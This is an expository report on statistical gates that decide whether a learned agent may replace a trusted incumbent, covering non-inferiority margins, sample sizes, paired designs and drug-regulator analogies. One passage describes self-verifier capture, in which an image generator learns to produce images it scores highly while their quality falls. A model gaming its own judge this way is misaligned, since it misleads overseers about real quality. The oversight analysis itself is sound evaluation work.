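# Statistical tests for letting a learned agent override a trusted incumbent

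## The decision and the statistical ideas behind it

The *incumbent* is the trusted system now in charge, and the *candidate* is a learned agent, or an update to one, that could act in its place. An *oversight layer*, which may be a person, a monitor or a program, decides whose behaviour takes effect. When it applies a fixed rule, it is also called the gate. The decision is statistical because nobody knows exactly how good the candidate is, so the oversight layer has to judge it from a sample of its behaviour.

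Suppose an incumbent completes 90% of its tasks, such as customer requests or software repairs. A developer trains a candidate and runs it on some trial tasks. The oversight layer must choose between the two.

### Three forms of override

In the simplest override, the candidate replaces the incumbent on every task from then on. That decision depends on how the two compare over the whole mix of tasks.

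The candidate may instead act only in some situations and leave the rest to the incumbent. Suppose that 80% of tasks are routine and 20% are unusual. The incumbent completes 95% of the routine tasks and 70% of the unusual ones, or 90% overall. The candidate completes 90% and 85%, or 89% overall. Replacing the incumbent entirely would lower the overall rate by one percentage point, but giving the candidate only the unusual tasks would raise it to 93%. This requires knowing which tasks are unusual and having enough evidence about those tasks alone.

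The incumbent may also be a learned agent, with its next version as the candidate. The decision then recurs with every release, and each version that passes becomes the incumbent for the next comparison.

### An engineering ancestor: the Simplex architecture

Control engineers faced the problem of updating working systems long before learned agents were common. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated equipment because any change might stop production. In one anecdote, a research department improved a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had taken the whole process down.

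Their remedy was the Simplex architecture, a software design for upgrading a system while it runs. The new unit first receives live inputs and computes its outputs, which the system monitors but does not use. Once those outputs settle, the system turns the old unit off and the new one on. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the design on a process used to make semiconductors.

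Engineers have since applied Simplex to learned controllers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, and a monitor that switches between them. They tried it on a pendulum and a small rover. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe Simplex as a verified backup controller that overrides unsafe actions. In their usage, the trusted system overrides the newcomer, which is the reverse of the override this report considers. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement that the backup be verified in advance and relies on checks at run time. The design is still current, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*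 (2026) builds its runtime layer on it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws written for the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary could handle. The general Simplex rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others, even if their quality is uncertain. The rule can be this permissive because the backup can still recover from a bad command.

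It can also miss a candidate that never issues a dangerous command but finishes fewer tasks. The 1995 design included performance requirements, such as response time and tracking error, but a monitor can check those as the machine runs. A drop in completion rate from 90% to 87% isn't visible in any single task, so detecting it takes many tasks and a statistical test.

### Policies, values and errors

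A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Its *value* is its expected score on a stated distribution of tasks. If a completed task scores 1 and a failed task 0, the incumbent's value is 0.90. A policy's value can change with the distribution even if the policy stays the same. If half the tasks were unusual instead of a fifth, the incumbent's value would fall to 0.825 and the candidate's would be 0.875.

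An evaluation only estimates the value. Suppose the incumbent completes 90% and the candidate 89% of equally large, separate random samples of tasks. The observed difference is one point in the incumbent's favour. How far the true difference might lie from it depends on the number of tasks. The usual approximation to a *lower confidence bound* is

L = d − 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where d is the candidate's observed rate minus the incumbent's, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n is the number of tasks each agent attempted. With 100 tasks each, L is −9.5 points. With 2,000 tasks each it is −2.9 points. If someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, a bound computed this way would lie below the true difference about 97.5% of the time. (Running both agents on the same tasks usually gives a tighter bound, with a slightly different formula.)

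A *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test rejects only if the data are strong evidence against it. For a cautious gate, the null hypothesis is that the candidate does not meet the standard. Approving a candidate that falls short is a *false approval*, or type I error, and refusing one that meets the standard is a type II error. *Power* is the probability that a candidate of some stated quality passes, so a gate with 80% power for a candidate that meets the standard wrongly refuses it one time in five.

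At a fixed sample size, reducing the chance of wrongly approving the agent increases the chance of wrongly rejecting it. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore report two rates. The mistake rate is the chance that a method returns a policy worse than the baseline (their word for the incumbent), and the improvement rate is the chance that it returns a better one. Both rates are zero for a gate that never approves anything.

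### Superior, non-inferior, equivalent

The standard can take three forms. A candidate is *superior* if its value is higher than the incumbent's. It is *non-inferior* if its value is no more than a margin below the incumbent's. This margin is the largest loss the oversight layer allows, and it is fixed before anyone sees the data. The candidate is *equivalent* if the two values differ by less than a margin in either direction.

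People usually tolerate a loss because the candidate has some other advantage, such as lower cost. A candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent and half the price will almost never pass a superiority test, however many tasks it attempts.

The draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), defines all three standards using one 95% confidence interval for the difference. Superiority requires the whole interval to lie above zero, non-inferiority requires it to lie above minus the margin, and equivalence requires it to lie between minus and plus the margin. Each rule holds the probability of a false conclusion to 2.5%. The table applies these rules to the example with an illustrative margin of five points. The incumbent completes 90% of its sample in every row.

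| Candidate's result | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of 2,000 tasks | +4.4 to +7.6 | yes | yes | no |
| 89% of 2,000 tasks | −2.9 to +0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| 87.5% of 2,000 tasks | −4.5 to −0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 90% of 100 tasks | −8.3 to +8.3 | no | no | no |
| 86% of 100 tasks | −13.0 to +5.0 | no | no | no |

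The candidate at 96% is non-inferior without being equivalent, because it may well be more than five points better. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, likewise explains that the interest is one-sided, so a better drug would pass. The candidate at 87.5% passes because its loss is smaller than the margin, even though the data show that it is worse than the incumbent. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on whether the margin was sensible.

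The results in the rows with 100 tasks don't settle whether the candidate is as good as the incumbent, even where the two scores are identical. An ordinary significance test takes "no difference" as its null hypothesis and yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good. If the candidate completes 86 tasks out of 100 and the incumbent completes 90, the p-value is about 0.38, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a candidate 13 percentage points worse, so it is a mistake to conclude, as people often do, that the candidate is as good as the incumbent.

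Such a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, as *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reminds biologists. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example with heart rates, in which any difference of up to three beats per minute is treated as negligible. When two small groups are compared, the p-value is 0.28, and the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. With many more measurements and the same three-beat limit, the result is still "no significant difference", but the groups now pass the test for equivalence.

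Letting the candidate through unless the difference is significant also rewards weak evaluations, which is a worse defect. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) criticise replication projects that counted a second non-significant result as a success, because a small enough sample can virtually always produce one. The approval rule has the same problem. Suppose a candidate's true completion rate is 85%, five points below the incumbent's. With 100 tasks per agent, the significance test misses the gap about four times in five, and the candidate is approved. With 2,000 tasks each, the test almost always detects the gap, so a developer who wanted approval would do best to test as little as possible.

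### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose the incumbent completes 90% of tasks and the chosen agent will handle 10,000. Approving a candidate that really completes 85% would cause about 500 extra failures, and refusing one that really completes 95% would lead to about 500 avoidable failures. On this count the two errors do equal harm, so the usual preference for the incumbent needs some other justification.

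The two errors differ partly in how easily they can be undone. A developer can bring back a wrongly refused candidate with more data, but a false approval does damage before anyone notices, and some of that damage is permanent. The incumbent's failures are also familiar, and people have often arranged their work around them, whereas a new agent can fail in ways that nobody has prepared for. An average completion rate hides these differences because ten botched refunds lower it as much as ten deleted databases.

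Drug regulators reason in a similar way. Falsely concluding that a drug works is bad for public health, and the FDA acknowledges "a powerful tendency to be conservative" in both the margin and the analysis. Even when a drug passes the test, the EMA still weighs its overall benefits and risks and the quality of the trial. For learned policies, Sawarni and colleagues use a strict form of the same default, in which the new policy replaces the incumbent only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero.

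Keeping the incumbent by default can block real improvements, and this loss is easy to overlook because the improvements never happen. Sha and colleagues called industry's conservative habits reasonable, but in the same passage blamed them for eroding productivity and quality. The loss also depends on the amount of testing, and a strict rule with a small test set will reject most good candidates. For example, suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the test uses a five-point margin and a 2.5% limit on false approvals. The candidate passes only about 22% of the time with 100 tasks per agent, 75% with 500, and 96% with 1,000.

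Keeping the incumbent can also be risky. Its 90% record comes from past tasks. If the work shifts towards the unusual tasks, the incumbent's performance will fall while the gate still lacks enough evidence about the learned agent.

### Where the methods come from

The non-inferiority test grew out of active-control drug trials, which compare a new treatment with an existing one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Most such trials aim to show that the new drug works at all, and FDA warns that a pass does not mean the drug is as effective as its comparator. EMA separates that aim from a direct claim about relative efficacy, which is closer to what an oversight layer needs. Both agencies' guidance concerns medicines, so it applies to a learned agent only by analogy. A second set of methods comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from scores, and specifically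 from work on logged data, which records situations, the actions an earlier policy took, and the results. These records don't show what other actions would have led to, so the value of a new policy has to be inferred. Safe policy improvement methods infer it and return a new policy only with a high-probability guarantee on its performance relative to the incumbent. Among early examples, Sawarni and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Thomas and colleagues that uses a hypothesis test to choose between the two policies. These methods already concern policies, so they need no analogy with medicine, but the version Sawarni and colleagues study covers a single choice between two actions, which is much simpler than carrying out whole tasks.

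## How a non-inferiority test decides whether the candidate may take over

Under a non-inferiority test, the candidate may take over only if the lower confidence bound on the performance difference (candidate minus incumbent) is greater than the negative of the margin.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the incumbent completes about 90% of its tasks and the oversight layer will tolerate a loss of up to five percentage points. It writes down this margin, M, before the evaluation starts. (Choosing the number takes evidence and judgement of its own.) With δ for the true difference, candidate minus incumbent, the two hypotheses are

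H₀: δ ≤ −M (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)

H₁: δ > −M (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The FDA writes the same test with the difference reversed, as control minus test drug, and requires the upper bound to be below M. Either way, the candidate bears the burden of proof, so a small evaluation no longer works in its favour.

Next, each agent attempts 800 tasks drawn at random from the kind of work the winner will do. The incumbent completes 720 and the candidate 712, so the observed difference is −1 point. Its standard error, from the formula in the previous section, is 1.53 points. The lower bound is −1 − 1.96 × 1.53, or −4.0 points. This is above −5, so the candidate passes the gate.

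Of the candidates that should fail, one exactly five points worse than the incumbent is the most likely to pass. Its true difference is −5, so it passes only when the bound is above the true difference, which happens 2.5% of the time. Worse candidates pass less often, and one that is eight points worse would pass this evaluation less than once in a thousand attempts.

### Approved, shown to be worse, or inconclusive

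The table keeps the incumbent at 720 out of 800 and varies the candidate's result.

| Candidate completes | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Result with a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 712 (89%) | −4.0 to +2.0 | approved |
| 696 (87%) | −6.1 to +0.1 | inconclusive |
| 688 (86%) | −7.2 to −0.8 | worse than the incumbent, but inconclusive about the margin |
| 648 (81%) | −12.4 to −5.6 | shown to be worse by more than the margin |

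The gate keeps the incumbent in every row but the top one, though the developer should respond differently to each refusal. The candidate at 81% needs more training, and more testing would be wasted on it. The candidate at 87% may well be acceptable, and a larger evaluation could show whether it is. The developer has to plan that evaluation in advance, because adding tasks until the bound clears the margin raises the chance of a false approval.

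A candidate can also pass with its whole interval below zero, like the one in the previous section that completed 87.5% of 2,000 tasks. The FDA lists this case among the possible trial results and counts it as non-inferior. EFSPI (2025), the European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected in comments on the FDA's approach that the same results could then support conclusions of both inferiority and non-inferiority. The two conclusions are compatible, but if a proven loss of two or three points would be unacceptable, a margin that allows it is too wide, and this should be checked before the evaluation.

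### Testing for superiority on the same data

An approved candidate may be better than the incumbent. The oversight layer can test this without new data by checking whether the same lower bound is also above zero.

Adding the superiority test doesn't raise the chance of a false conclusion, as a second test usually would, because any candidate that passes it also passes the non-inferiority test. If the candidate is really worse by five points or more, both conclusions would be false, but either one requires the bound to lie above −5, which has a probability of at most 2.5%. If the candidate ties with the incumbent or loses by less than five points, only the conclusion of superiority would be false, and it requires a bound above zero, which again has a probability of at most 2.5%. If the candidate is better, both conclusions are true.

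The FDA allows this sequence without a correction for multiple tests when a trial has one primary outcome and one dose of the new drug. By analogy, a gate would need one score and one candidate to qualify. A developer who submits several versions, or measures speed and politeness as well as completion, needs a plan for the order of the tests and the error allowed for each. The EMA draft is stricter because it treats the superiority test as another non-inferiority test, with a margin of zero. Under the draft, sponsors should specify that step in advance and include it in a formal procedure for multiple tests, even when both tests use the same interval.

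Switching from superiority to non-inferiority is much harder to justify. Suppose a developer tries to prove the candidate is better, gets the 87% result in the table, and then proposes a non-inferiority test with a margin of seven points. The bound of −6.1 falls within that margin, but only because the developer chose the margin after seeing the bound. The EMA calls such a change "rarely acceptable". The FDA will consider non-inferiority after a failed superiority test only if the trial already had the features of a non-inferiority trial, including a margin fixed beforehand.

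### How many tasks the test needs

For separate samples of equal size, the usual formula for the number of tasks per agent is

n = (1.96 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M + δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true completion rates of the incumbent and the candidate. The 1.96 limits false approvals to 2.5%, and the 1.282 gives 90% power. If both agents complete 90% of tasks, δ is zero and the term in square brackets is 0.18. The numerator is then about 1.892. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 757 tasks per agent for a five-point margin. Dividing by 0.02² gives about 4,730 for a two-point margin, so a margin two and a half times narrower takes more than six times as many tasks.

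The number of tasks needed depends heavily on how good the candidate really is. With a five-point margin, a candidate that completes 91% needs about 500 tasks for the same power. One that completes 89% needs about 1,230, and one that completes 88% needs about 2,280, even though a loss of two points is well within the margin. A developer who chooses the number of tasks by assuming a tie, but has a slightly worse candidate, will probably get an inconclusive result.

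The number of tasks needed also depends on the completion rate. If both agents completed half their tasks instead of 90%, outcomes would vary more, and testing against the five-point margin would require about 2,100 tasks per agent.

These rates are guesses at the planning stage, so a developer may want to revise the sample size once some results are in. The FDA suggests considering designs that can enlarge the sample at planned interim checks. The EMA draft warns that re-estimating the sample size could substantially inflate the false-conclusion rate of a non-inferiority test, even when the person doing it is blinded, meaning they cannot see which treatment produced which results. It advises against blinded re-estimation unless special methods control the error. For a gate, the simplest course is to plan the sample size for a candidate slightly worse than the developer expects.

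### Running both agents on the same tasks

With separate samples, one agent may draw harder tasks than the other, and the sample has to be large enough to average out that luck. Two agents can often attempt the same tasks from the same starting point, which removes it. Tasks that both complete, or both fail, then add nothing to the difference. What counts is the tasks that split the agents. If the candidate alone completes b tasks out of n and the incumbent alone completes c, then

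d = (b − c)/n and L = d − 1.96 × √[(s − d²)/n]

where s is the share of tasks that split them, (b + c)/n. For equally good agents, the required number of pairs is about 10.51 × s/M². If 8% of tasks split the agents, a five-point margin takes about 336 pairs. That is 672 runs in all, against 1,514 with separate samples.

The test needs fewer tasks because the two agents fail on the same hard ones. If two agents with 90% success rates failed independently, exactly one would fail on 18% of tasks, and the formula would again give 757 tasks.

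*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) provides a real example. REFLEX is an agent design in which a small decision model, Jev, chooses among fixed options, such as which tool to call. It hands over to a strong language model when its confidence is low or the task calls for free-form text. The comparator, which serves as the incumbent, uses the strong model throughout. The outcomes on 100 simulated tool-use tasks were as follows.

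| | REFLEX succeeds | REFLEX fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone succeeds | 87 | 1 |
| Strong model alone fails | 8 | 4 |

REFLEX leads by 95% to 88%. The paired formula gives an interval for the difference of +1.3 to +12.7 points. Treating the same results as two separate samples would give −0.7 to +14.7, which includes zero and so would no longer show that REFLEX did better. Wu and Lim used McNemar's test, which uses only the nine tasks on which the two agents' results differed, and obtained a p-value of 0.039.

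### A point estimate in place of a bound

Wu and Lim then repeated the comparison with three different strong models to see whether REFLEX could reduce the use of each without lowering success much. Their preregistered acceptance rule allowed an observed loss of at most two points. They computed the intervals with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random thousands of times and records how much the difference varies.

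| Strong model | Alone | With REFLEX | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Observed loss at most 2 points? | Lower bound above −2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91% | 95% | −1 to +9 | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 98% | −5 to 0 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 86% | 0 to 0 | yes | yes |

REFLEX made 66% to 72% fewer calls to the strong models, an advantage that makes a small loss worth considering. All three versions met the registered rule, but Kimi's did not meet the confidence-bound rule. Wu and Lim report this and state that the registered rule was not a formal non-inferiority test. If a candidate's true loss is exactly two points, its observed loss will be two points or less about half the time, so the registered rule would approve it that often, compared with 2.5% of the time under the confidence-bound rule.

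DeepSeek's pass is also weaker than it looks. The two versions succeeded on exactly the same 86 tasks, so every redrawn sample showed a difference of zero and the bootstrap interval had no width. But if REFLEX really lost two tasks in every hundred and gained none, a sample of 100 would still show no difference about 13% of the time. That is far more than 2.5%, so these data cannot exclude a two-point loss. The EMA requires sponsors to fix the interval method in advance, and a gate should also check that the method works with very few split tasks.

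A hundred tasks were probably too few for a two-point margin. If one agent succeeds and the other fails on 9% of tasks, as in the earlier run, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by about four points on those hundred tasks to pass. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would need about 2,360 paired tasks for a 90% chance of passing. Wu and Lim's external test used only 60 customer-service tasks. REFLEX succeeded on 85% of them, against 90% for the strong model alone, and cost 3.7 times less per task. The interval for the difference in success ran from −15 to +5 points, and Wu and Lim correctly describe that difference as unresolved.

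### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

When tasks are scarce, a developer may run each one several times. A language-model agent's results can vary between runs even with the sampling temperature at zero, a setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Wu and Lim ran the strong Qwen model alone twice at that setting, with the same prompts and the same 100 tasks. It succeeded on 88 tasks in one run and 91 in the other, and 15 tasks changed outcome. Fewer tasks had differed in outcome between the model and REFLEX. If 15% is typical, even an exact copy of the incumbent would need about 630 pairs to have a 90% chance of passing a test with a five-point margin.

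Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise. It can't show how the agents would do on tasks outside the set, though, and the gate's decision concerns the whole distribution of tasks. Ten runs of one refund request mostly measure that refund request. A standard approximation for k tasks with m runs each is

effective sample size = k × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. In a paired comparison, the results are the differences between the two agents. With 100 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 182 independent ones. However many runs the developer adds, the total will never exceed 200. The analysis should therefore treat each task as one cluster, for example by averaging its runs before computing the interval.

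Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) faced this problem with very few tasks in *Stateful CARS*, which presents a method of the same name for making agents obey rules that depend on earlier events, such as issuing a refund only after confirming ownership. They tested one component with live agents, a wrapper that remembers which tool calls have failed and blocks similar ones later. They ran two older Claude models with and without the wrapper on the first 15 of 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. With the wrapper, Sonnet 4.5 went from 7 passes to 8, and Haiku 3 went from 3 to 1.

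Six variants of the experiment were then tested for non-inferiority with a margin of ten points. Four failed because their intervals were too wide, which is not evidence that the wrapper did harm. Of two variants with the same Haiku configuration, one fell 13.3 points and the other rose 13.3.

The six variants supplied 90 paired runs, but all on the same 15 tasks. Shihab and colleagues therefore resampled whole tasks and obtained a difference of zero, with an interval from −8.9 to +10.0 points. Resampling the 90 runs as if they were independent gave −8.9 to +8.9. The lower bound nominally clears the ten-point margin in both analyses, but Shihab and colleagues concluded that 15 tasks could not establish non-inferiority. They were right to be cautious, because bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few clusters, and the usual small-sample correction would move the lower bound to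 roughly −10.7, outside the margin. The pooled figure also averages over two different models, and a gate would approve only one of them.

They estimate that a proper test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks. The two Sonnet versions had different results on 5 of the 15 tasks. At that rate, the formula for pairs gives about 350 tasks for a test with a ten-point margin, which is within the estimated range. Even with the full set of 115 tasks, an equally good candidate would pass slightly less than half the time.

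## How large a loss to allow: setting the margin

The five-point margin in the earlier examples was only an illustration. A real margin needs a justification, and drug regulators set one in two steps. They first work out the largest loss that would still leave a new drug better than placebo. They then decide how much of that loss patients should have to accept.

### M1 and M2

The first step uses past trials that compared the existing drug with placebo. M1 is the part of the drug's advantage that those trials reliably support. In an example from EMA, the estimated advantage was 13 points on an outcome scale, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The true advantage could plausibly be as low as 10, so M1 is 10. A new drug that loses less than 10 points against the existing one should still beat placebo.

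The FDA stresses that the new trial usually has no placebo group, so M1, the existing drug's advantage over placebo, is an assumption based on past trials. Suppose the margin is 10 points but the existing drug's real advantage in the new trial is only 8. A new drug could then be 9 points worse than the existing one, and so 1 point worse than placebo, and still fall within the margin. M1 also depends on which past trials are included in the estimate. The EMA therefore asks sponsors to search for trials systematically, document how they chose them, and allow for disappointing trials that may have gone unpublished.

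M2 is the largest loss clinicians would accept. It can't exceed M1 and is usually smaller. Sponsors often set it by choosing a share of M1 that the new drug must preserve. In EMA's example, preserving 60% of the 10 points leaves a margin of 4 points.

The preserved share protects patients from losing most of an effective treatment's benefit. It also provides a buffer in case the existing drug's advantage has shrunk since the old trials. The EMA accepts the share as a buffer, but not as proof that the loss it still allows is tolerable. Losing 40% of a very large advantage over placebo could be disastrous for patients.

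### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

Regulators and statisticians disagree about how to combine the old trials with the new one. Let h be the existing drug's estimated advantage over placebo in the old trials, and d the new drug's result minus the existing drug's in the new trial. Let f be the share of the existing drug's advantage that the new drug must preserve. SE is the standard error of an estimate.

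The fixed-margin method turns the old trials into a single number before the new trial starts. The new drug passes if

d − 1.96 × SE(d) > −M, where M = (1 − f) × [h − 1.96 × SE(h)]

The synthesis method never sets a margin in points. It treats the old and new results as parts of one estimate, and the new drug passes if

d + (1 − f) × h − 1.96 × √[SE(d)² + (1 − f)² × SE(h)²] > 0

Both methods compare the same quantity, d + (1 − f) × h, with an allowance for error. The fixed-margin method adds the errors from the old and new trials, as if both estimates were off in the same direction. The synthesis method combines them as independent errors, which gives a smaller allowance and makes the test easier to pass.

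In the EMA's example, the new drug leads by 5 points with a standard error of 3.06, and it passes under both methods. If it had led by only 1.5 points, it would have failed under the fixed-margin method, because the lower bound in the new trial would be −4.5 and the margin is 4. It would still have passed under the synthesis method, whose formula would give about +0.6.

In its 2010 draft guidance, the FDA called the fixed-margin approach preferable. *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials* (Huitfeldt and Hummel, 2011) sets out the objections of EFSPI's statisticians. They preferred the synthesis method because it uses the data more efficiently, and they said the draft was wrong to suggest that the fixed-margin method avoids assuming that the old advantage still holds.

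EFSPI's larger complaint was about M2. A drug tested against placebo only has to beat placebo, whereas a drug tested against an existing treatment also has to preserve a share of that treatment's effect. Two equally good drugs could then face different standards because their trials were designed differently or because one reached the regulator first. EFSPI proposed that meeting M1 should be enough, perhaps with some discount for the weaknesses of an indirect comparison. EFSPI said this would also remove the "uncomfortable need" for a subjective decision about the share.

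The FDA kept M2 in its final 2016 guidance. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the agency did not redefine M2, although companies had called the existing definition vague and subjective.

The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline falls between the two positions. It says the synthesis method might be acceptable, with enough justification, for showing that a drug beats placebo. The sponsor should then preserve a share of the existing drug's advantage over placebo that is notably larger than zero, because the method has no protection if that advantage has shrunk. The fixed-margin method has some protection, but how much depends on the new trial's standard error, which nobody knows in advance. For claims about how the new drug compares with the existing one, the draft accepts only a fixed margin, because clinicians have to judge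 a loss in units they understand. The agency still listed the guideline as a draft in August 2026, although the public consultation had closed on 31 May.

An oversight layer has less reason than a drug company to stop at M1. EFSPI's argument assumes that the aim is to show that the new drug works at all. Huitfeldt and Hummel also wrote that whether a new drug has to preserve part of the effect should depend on whether an effective therapy exists, not on the trial's design. An oversight layer that might replace a good incumbent always has an effective alternative, so by that principle it should require the learned agent to preserve part of the incumbent's effect. It also needs a fixed margin, because the people affected will want to know how many more tasks might fail.

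### A null policy in place of placebo

By analogy, a gate can use a *null policy*, a deliberately weak comparator such as taking no action, in place of a placebo.

Suppose the incumbent responds to alerts from a company's servers. About 65% of the problems clear up without intervention, and the incumbent raises that to 90%. Its estimated advantage over inaction is 25 points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 30, so M1 is the lower bound, 20 points. If the oversight layer is set to preserve half of that, the margin is 10 points.

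M1 is most useful when the incumbent is weak. If the interval ran from 3 to 9 points, M1 would be 3, and a five-point margin could let through a candidate worse than leaving the alerts alone. If the interval included zero, the incumbent would have no demonstrated advantage to preserve.

The choice of null policy can change the margin a great deal. An agent that restarted servers at random might make things worse and resolve only 30% of problems. The incumbent's advantage over that agent would be about 60 points, so preserving half of it would allow a loss of nearly 30 points. A sensible null policy is whatever would happen if there were no agent.

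Unlike drug companies, developers can often run the null policy on test copies of the same tasks, alongside both agents, without hurting anyone. The medical equivalent is a trial that compares the new drug, the existing drug and placebo. EMA considers this the best design scientifically, but it is often hard to justify ethically. Evaluating all three policies together gives an up-to-date estimate of M1 and a direct test of whether the candidate beats inaction, but developers still have to choose M2.

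### Whether ten points is tolerable

A ten-point loss would lower the completion rate from 90% to 80%, doubling the share of failures and leaving 1,000 more alerts unresolved in every 10,000. The company might accept this in exchange for a much cheaper agent if an unresolved alert means that an internal web page loads slowly for a few minutes, but not if it means that a hospital loses access to patient records. The data, M1 and the preserved half are identical in the two cases, so the company can't choose M2 using statistics alone.

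A rough cost calculation can help. Suppose the candidate saves $0.50 per task. The loss at which the company breaks even is the saving per task divided by the cost of a failure:

| Cost of one extra failure | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| $5 | 10 points |
| $10 | 5 points |
| $50 | 1 point |

At the break-even loss the company gains nothing by switching, so M2 should be smaller than the figure in the table. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company, who may not share in the savings. The EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives about what loss is acceptable. For an agent, the closest equivalent to patient representatives would be the people who depend on its work.

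The EMA does not let sponsors justify a larger margin than usual with benefits they merely expect, such as fewer side effects. Sponsors should test for those benefits separately and let the regulator weigh them afterwards. A similar rule could work for a gate. The price of running an agent is known in advance, but a promised saving in staff time needs evidence before it is included in the calculation.

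If two agents each succeed on 90% of tasks and are tested on separate samples, a test with 90% power needs about 18,900 tasks per agent for a one-point margin, but only about 190 for a ten-point margin. A developer who can run only a few hundred tasks may be tempted to accept ten points. EMA says it is not good practice to pick an arbitrary margin because a trial can achieve it. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a loss that matters, the sponsor should admit that the trial can't show what was intended.

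### A margin based on the incumbent's advantage

Two AI papers from 2026 borrowed the non-inferiority test but set their margins very differently. Chen and Pan's *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) followed the drug regulators' approach fairly closely. They studied image generators that can also judge whether an image matches a prompt. Training such a model on its own judgements takes few resources, but the model can learn to produce images that it rates highly even as their quality falls.

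Their incumbent was a training method in which a separate judge model scores every image. The candidates used outside scores for only a small fraction of images and relied on the generator's own judgement for the rest. The null policy was a version of training with no outside scores at all. Chen and Pan set the margin as

margin = the larger of ½ × (incumbent − null) and 2 × SE

where SE is the sampling error in the score of the original model, before this training. On GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, the incumbent scored 56.0 for one of the generators and the null policy 44.9. Half of the gap is 5.55 points. Twice the standard error was only 2.7, so the first term set the margin, as it did on every test they ran. A candidate also had to pass on a second benchmark, DPG-Bench, with its own margin.

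One candidate used outside scores for just one image in 64. It scored 2.5 points below the incumbent on GenEval, with a lower bound of −4.3 on the difference, which was within the margin, so it passed. It passed because the null policy was training without outside scores, which had damaged the generator. If the null policy had been to leave the model at its original score of 49.5, the incumbent's advantage would have been 6.5 points. The margin would then have been half of that, 3.25 points, and the candidate would have failed.

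The margin was also somewhat generous because Chen and Pan halved the estimated gap, whereas the regulators would have started from its lower confidence bound. Using the lower bound would have made the GenEval margin roughly 4 points and the result borderline. In their sensitivity analysis, this candidate passes only if the rule allows it to lose at least 39.6% of the incumbent's advantage. The candidates that used more outside scores were less sensitive to the rule, and the best of them beat the incumbent outright.

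The second term in the formula is a floor, meant to prevent an implausibly tight margin when the incumbent's advantage is small. However, the floor can exceed the whole advantage. On DPG-Bench, the incumbent improved the other generator from 85.0 to 85.9, a gain of 0.9 points over the untouched model, but the floor was 0.96. With the untouched model as the null policy, the margin would have allowed a candidate to lose everything the incumbent had gained, which M1 is supposed to prevent.

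### A margin based on noise

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, derived their margin from measurement noise alone. Operon-S1 is a controller for agents that do long biology tasks. It hands recurring judgements, such as which files are relevant or whether to stop a slow computation, to a separate decision model. They wanted to know whether an agent with the controller scored no worse than the original agent, which they ran several times on each benchmark. Their margin was

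margin = 2.8 × σ / √R

where R is the number of runs of the original agent and σ is the standard deviation of its score from one run to the next. The table shows the results for one of the decision models they tried, Jev, which REFLEX also uses. All figures are in percentage points, and the protocolqa2 margin follows from the rounded σ.

| Benchmark | Tasks | R | σ | Margin | Jev's 95% interval | Non-inferior? |
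|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.9 to +1.1 | no |
| protocolqa2 | 125 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | −2.4 to +8.8 | yes |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | −11.8 to +4.4 | no |

Jev fails on SeqQA, even though the data rule out a loss of one point, and passes on protocolqa2, even though it could be more than two points worse there. This happens because the formula allows a larger loss when the measurement is noisier, and the original agent's score varied more from run to run on protocolqa2. Nothing about the tasks themselves suggests that a loss on protocolqa2 should matter so much less.

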